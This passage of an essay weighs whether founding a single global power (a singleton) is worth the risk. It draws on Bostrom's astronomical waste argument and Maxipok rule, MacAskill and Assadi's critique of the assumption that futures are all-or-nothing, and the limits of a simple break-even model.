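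If future people count as much as present ones, the delay itself sacrifices very little of the future's value, because 20 years is a tiny fraction of the billions of years that galaxies last. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates that humanity loses the potential for more than ten trillion lives for every second it delays settling the surrounding supercluster of galaxies, or more than six billion trillion lives over 20 years. He also calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. A patient founder should therefore hardly worry about how long the wait is, only about the dangers during it.

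Someone who cares only about people who already exist, or who will exist anyway, would reach a different answer. Bostrom points out that on this view, extinction would take perhaps 40 years of life from each of the roughly six billion people alive when he wrote, a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease. Existing people might also gain enormously if advanced technology arrived soon enough to stop them ageing. They might then have reason to prefer a riskier singleton now to a safer one that came after their deaths.

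### Maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome

Bostrom's later work recommends a simpler rule of thumb he calls "Maxipok". Under this rule, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule needs no estimates of *v* or *g* because it treats all acceptable futures as equal.

In the first case, the multipolar world has a 70 per cent chance of an acceptable outcome. If a bad singleton counts as an existential catastrophe, the singleton's chance is 0.9025 × *b*, so *b* must be at least 78 per cent for the singleton to match the multipolar world. The rule requires a much higher *b* than the model does because it treats a world worth 0.8 as no better than one worth 0.5.

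However, the answer is very different if the feared outcome is mediocre. A permanent order under which everyone was safe and comfortable but nobody could question the official morality might be worth 0.3. Under the model, founding a singleton would then require only an 18 per cent chance of benevolence. If such an order is a drastic enough loss of potential to be an existential catastrophe, the rule still requires 78 per cent. If it isn't, both kinds of singleton are acceptable, so the chance of an acceptable outcome is 90 per cent with a singleton and 70 per cent without one. The rule then favours founding one however small the chance of benevolence.

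The verdict depends on how large a loss must be to count as "drastic", and philosophers have not settled this. Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that it is not completely clear what makes an event an existential catastrophe. The exact threshold matters little if few likely futures fall near it, but it matters a great deal for a singleton, because its founders might deliberately accept a moderately worse world in exchange for safety.

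MacAskill and Assadi's *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which small terrorist groups have acquired bioweapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all future times. Bostrom's rule favours the government, since a 5 per cent loss is not drastic. But if the undiminished future is worth 1, the expected value is 0.95 with the government and 0.99 without it.

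*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) divides the effect of any action into two parts. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the average value of the future if people avoid one. The subscript *x* marks the action, and *b* here marks doing nothing:

change in expected value = (*P*ₓ − *P*_b) × *K*_b + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*_b)

The first part is the gain from a better chance of survival, and the second is the change in what survives. For the world government, these are +0.01 and −0.05. If the risk of extinction were 10 per cent instead of 1, the first part would be +0.10 and the government would be worth having. The example therefore shows that the rule can recommend a harmful singleton, but not that real proposals would be harmful.

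### Whether futures are all or nothing

The rule would rarely mislead anyone if nearly every future were either close to the best or close to worthless. In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi say that the rule depends on this assumption, which they call "Dichotomy". In the strict form they criticize, possible futures fall into two clusters with very little between them, and nothing people do can create a future outside the clusters. They consider three arguments for it.

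One argument is that any society good enough to survive would gradually improve until it was nearly ideal. MacAskill and Assadi answer that an immortal dictator might never come to care about what is valuable, so the dictator's world could be almost anywhere from very good to very bad. They also doubt that great wealth would free people to pursue moral aims, because no amount of wealth can satisfy many people who each want to be the richest.

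The second argument is that there may be a limit to how good a future can be, and that a fairly ordinary utopia would nearly reach it. If a hundred billion people were free, happy and at peace, few of us would accept a 99.9 per cent risk of painless extinction for a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better. But the argument works only if the limit lies in a narrow range, high enough that we are not already close to it and low enough that most surviving societies would reach it.

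Badness does not seem to have a similar limit, because making a world of torture ten times larger would seem to make it roughly ten times worse. MacAskill and Assadi calculate that humanity could reach about 10²² star systems. If a utopia around one star is nearly as good as possible, a future that used all those systems to produce suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as the utopia is good. Even a minuscule chance of that future would outweigh all the good that could be achieved. Someone who holds this view should therefore care about much more than survival and be extremely wary of giving anyone control of all those resources.

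Finally, the best use of resources might be so much better than ordinary uses that any future without it would be almost worthless. In support of this, more than half of the people in one survey said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But sensations such as brightness grow much more slowly than the stimuli that cause them, and some evidence suggests that pleasure behaves similarly. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this argument, which seems right, since surveys of human experience are very weak evidence about what minds could feel in the distant future.

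Their general objections are more convincing. Different groups might divide up space, and some might use their share well while others waste it, so the future as a whole could be worth any fraction of the best possible one. Uncertainty about which view of value is right also leaves room for intermediate futures. Someone who gives even odds to an all-or-nothing view and to a view that spreads futures evenly between 0 and 1 should put the chance of an intermediate future at about half. This reasoning can fail if one view makes the best futures vastly more valuable than the other does, but there is no agreed way to compare values across moral theories.

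They also reject the idea that the effects of everything short of extinction will eventually fade, because they think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

### Replies in defence of the rule

In an earlier version of the dispute, Beckstead (2013) argued in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* that Bostrom's reasoning supports improving any feature of the future that people can lastingly affect now. The framers of the US Constitution, for instance, could easily have written a different document, but the one they wrote is now hard to change. Preventing extinction would achieve far more than slightly improving social norms, but improving norms might be much easier.

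Bostrom replied that one can always make a principle safer by weakening it, but that a principle weakened to "do what is best" is useless. He added that his concept of existential risk already covers the worst kinds of lock-in, though he accepted that the concept is less useful if plausible futures vary continuously in quality, in which case one would need "a more complicated calculation". The break-even model is a crude attempt at such a calculation.

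A defender of the rule could also say that MacAskill and Assadi hold it to too high a standard. In their precise version, whenever the stakes for the distant future are highest, any action that is nearly the best overall must also be nearly the best at reducing existential risk. A rule of thumb can be useful despite some exceptions, so its critics would have to show that another rule people could follow would give better results. Governments that disagree about almost everything might agree to prevent extinction, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent.

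The rule might also work if *most* harmful kinds of lock-in destroy over nine-tenths of the future's value, as a permanent tyranny plausibly would, because it would then correctly count them as catastrophes. This is a good defence of using the rule to compare a tyranny with extinction, but it does not help with a mediocre permanent order, which a cautious and well-intentioned group of founders might create.

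The best general reason to put survival first is that extinction, unlike most mistakes, leaves no later generations to repair it. A singleton weakens this reason because it could prevent later generations from repairing other mistakes. The critics therefore have the better case on whether to found one. The chance of survival is a much better guide for choosing between proposals that would leave people equally able to correct their mistakes later.

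### What the model omits

The model includes only two worlds, but power can be centralised to many degrees. If a treaty covering only the most dangerous technologies cut *r* from 0.3 to 0.15 and *v* from 0.5 to 0.48, the multipolar world would be worth 0.41 instead of 0.35, and the break-even chance of benevolence would rise from 45 to 54 per cent. Supporters of a singleton should compare it with the best arrangement that states could realistically achieve, as well as with the present one.

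The model also gives each future a single value, as if everyone agreed on it. A devout believer and a secular hedonist might put the same singleton at opposite ends of the scale, and the founders' estimate of *g* would partly measure how closely the singleton matched their preferences. Averaging everybody's estimates would not solve this, because people would disagree about what the best future was and how much worse the others were. People might also object to being ruled without their consent even if the result was good, and a model that adds up outcomes does not account for that objection.

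The inputs are guesses, and they depend on one another. The distrust that makes a multipolar world dangerous would also make it harder to found a singleton peacefully, so a high *r* may go with a low *s* and a low *b*. A singleton founded jointly by rival powers might be more likely to be benevolent than one imposed by a single power, but the rivals might never reach agreement. The people most eager to create a singleton are also likely to overestimate their own benevolence the most. In the first case, founders who believed they had a 60 per cent chance of creating a good singleton, but really had a 40 per cent chance, would calculate that they should proceed, even though doing so would make the world worse in expectation.
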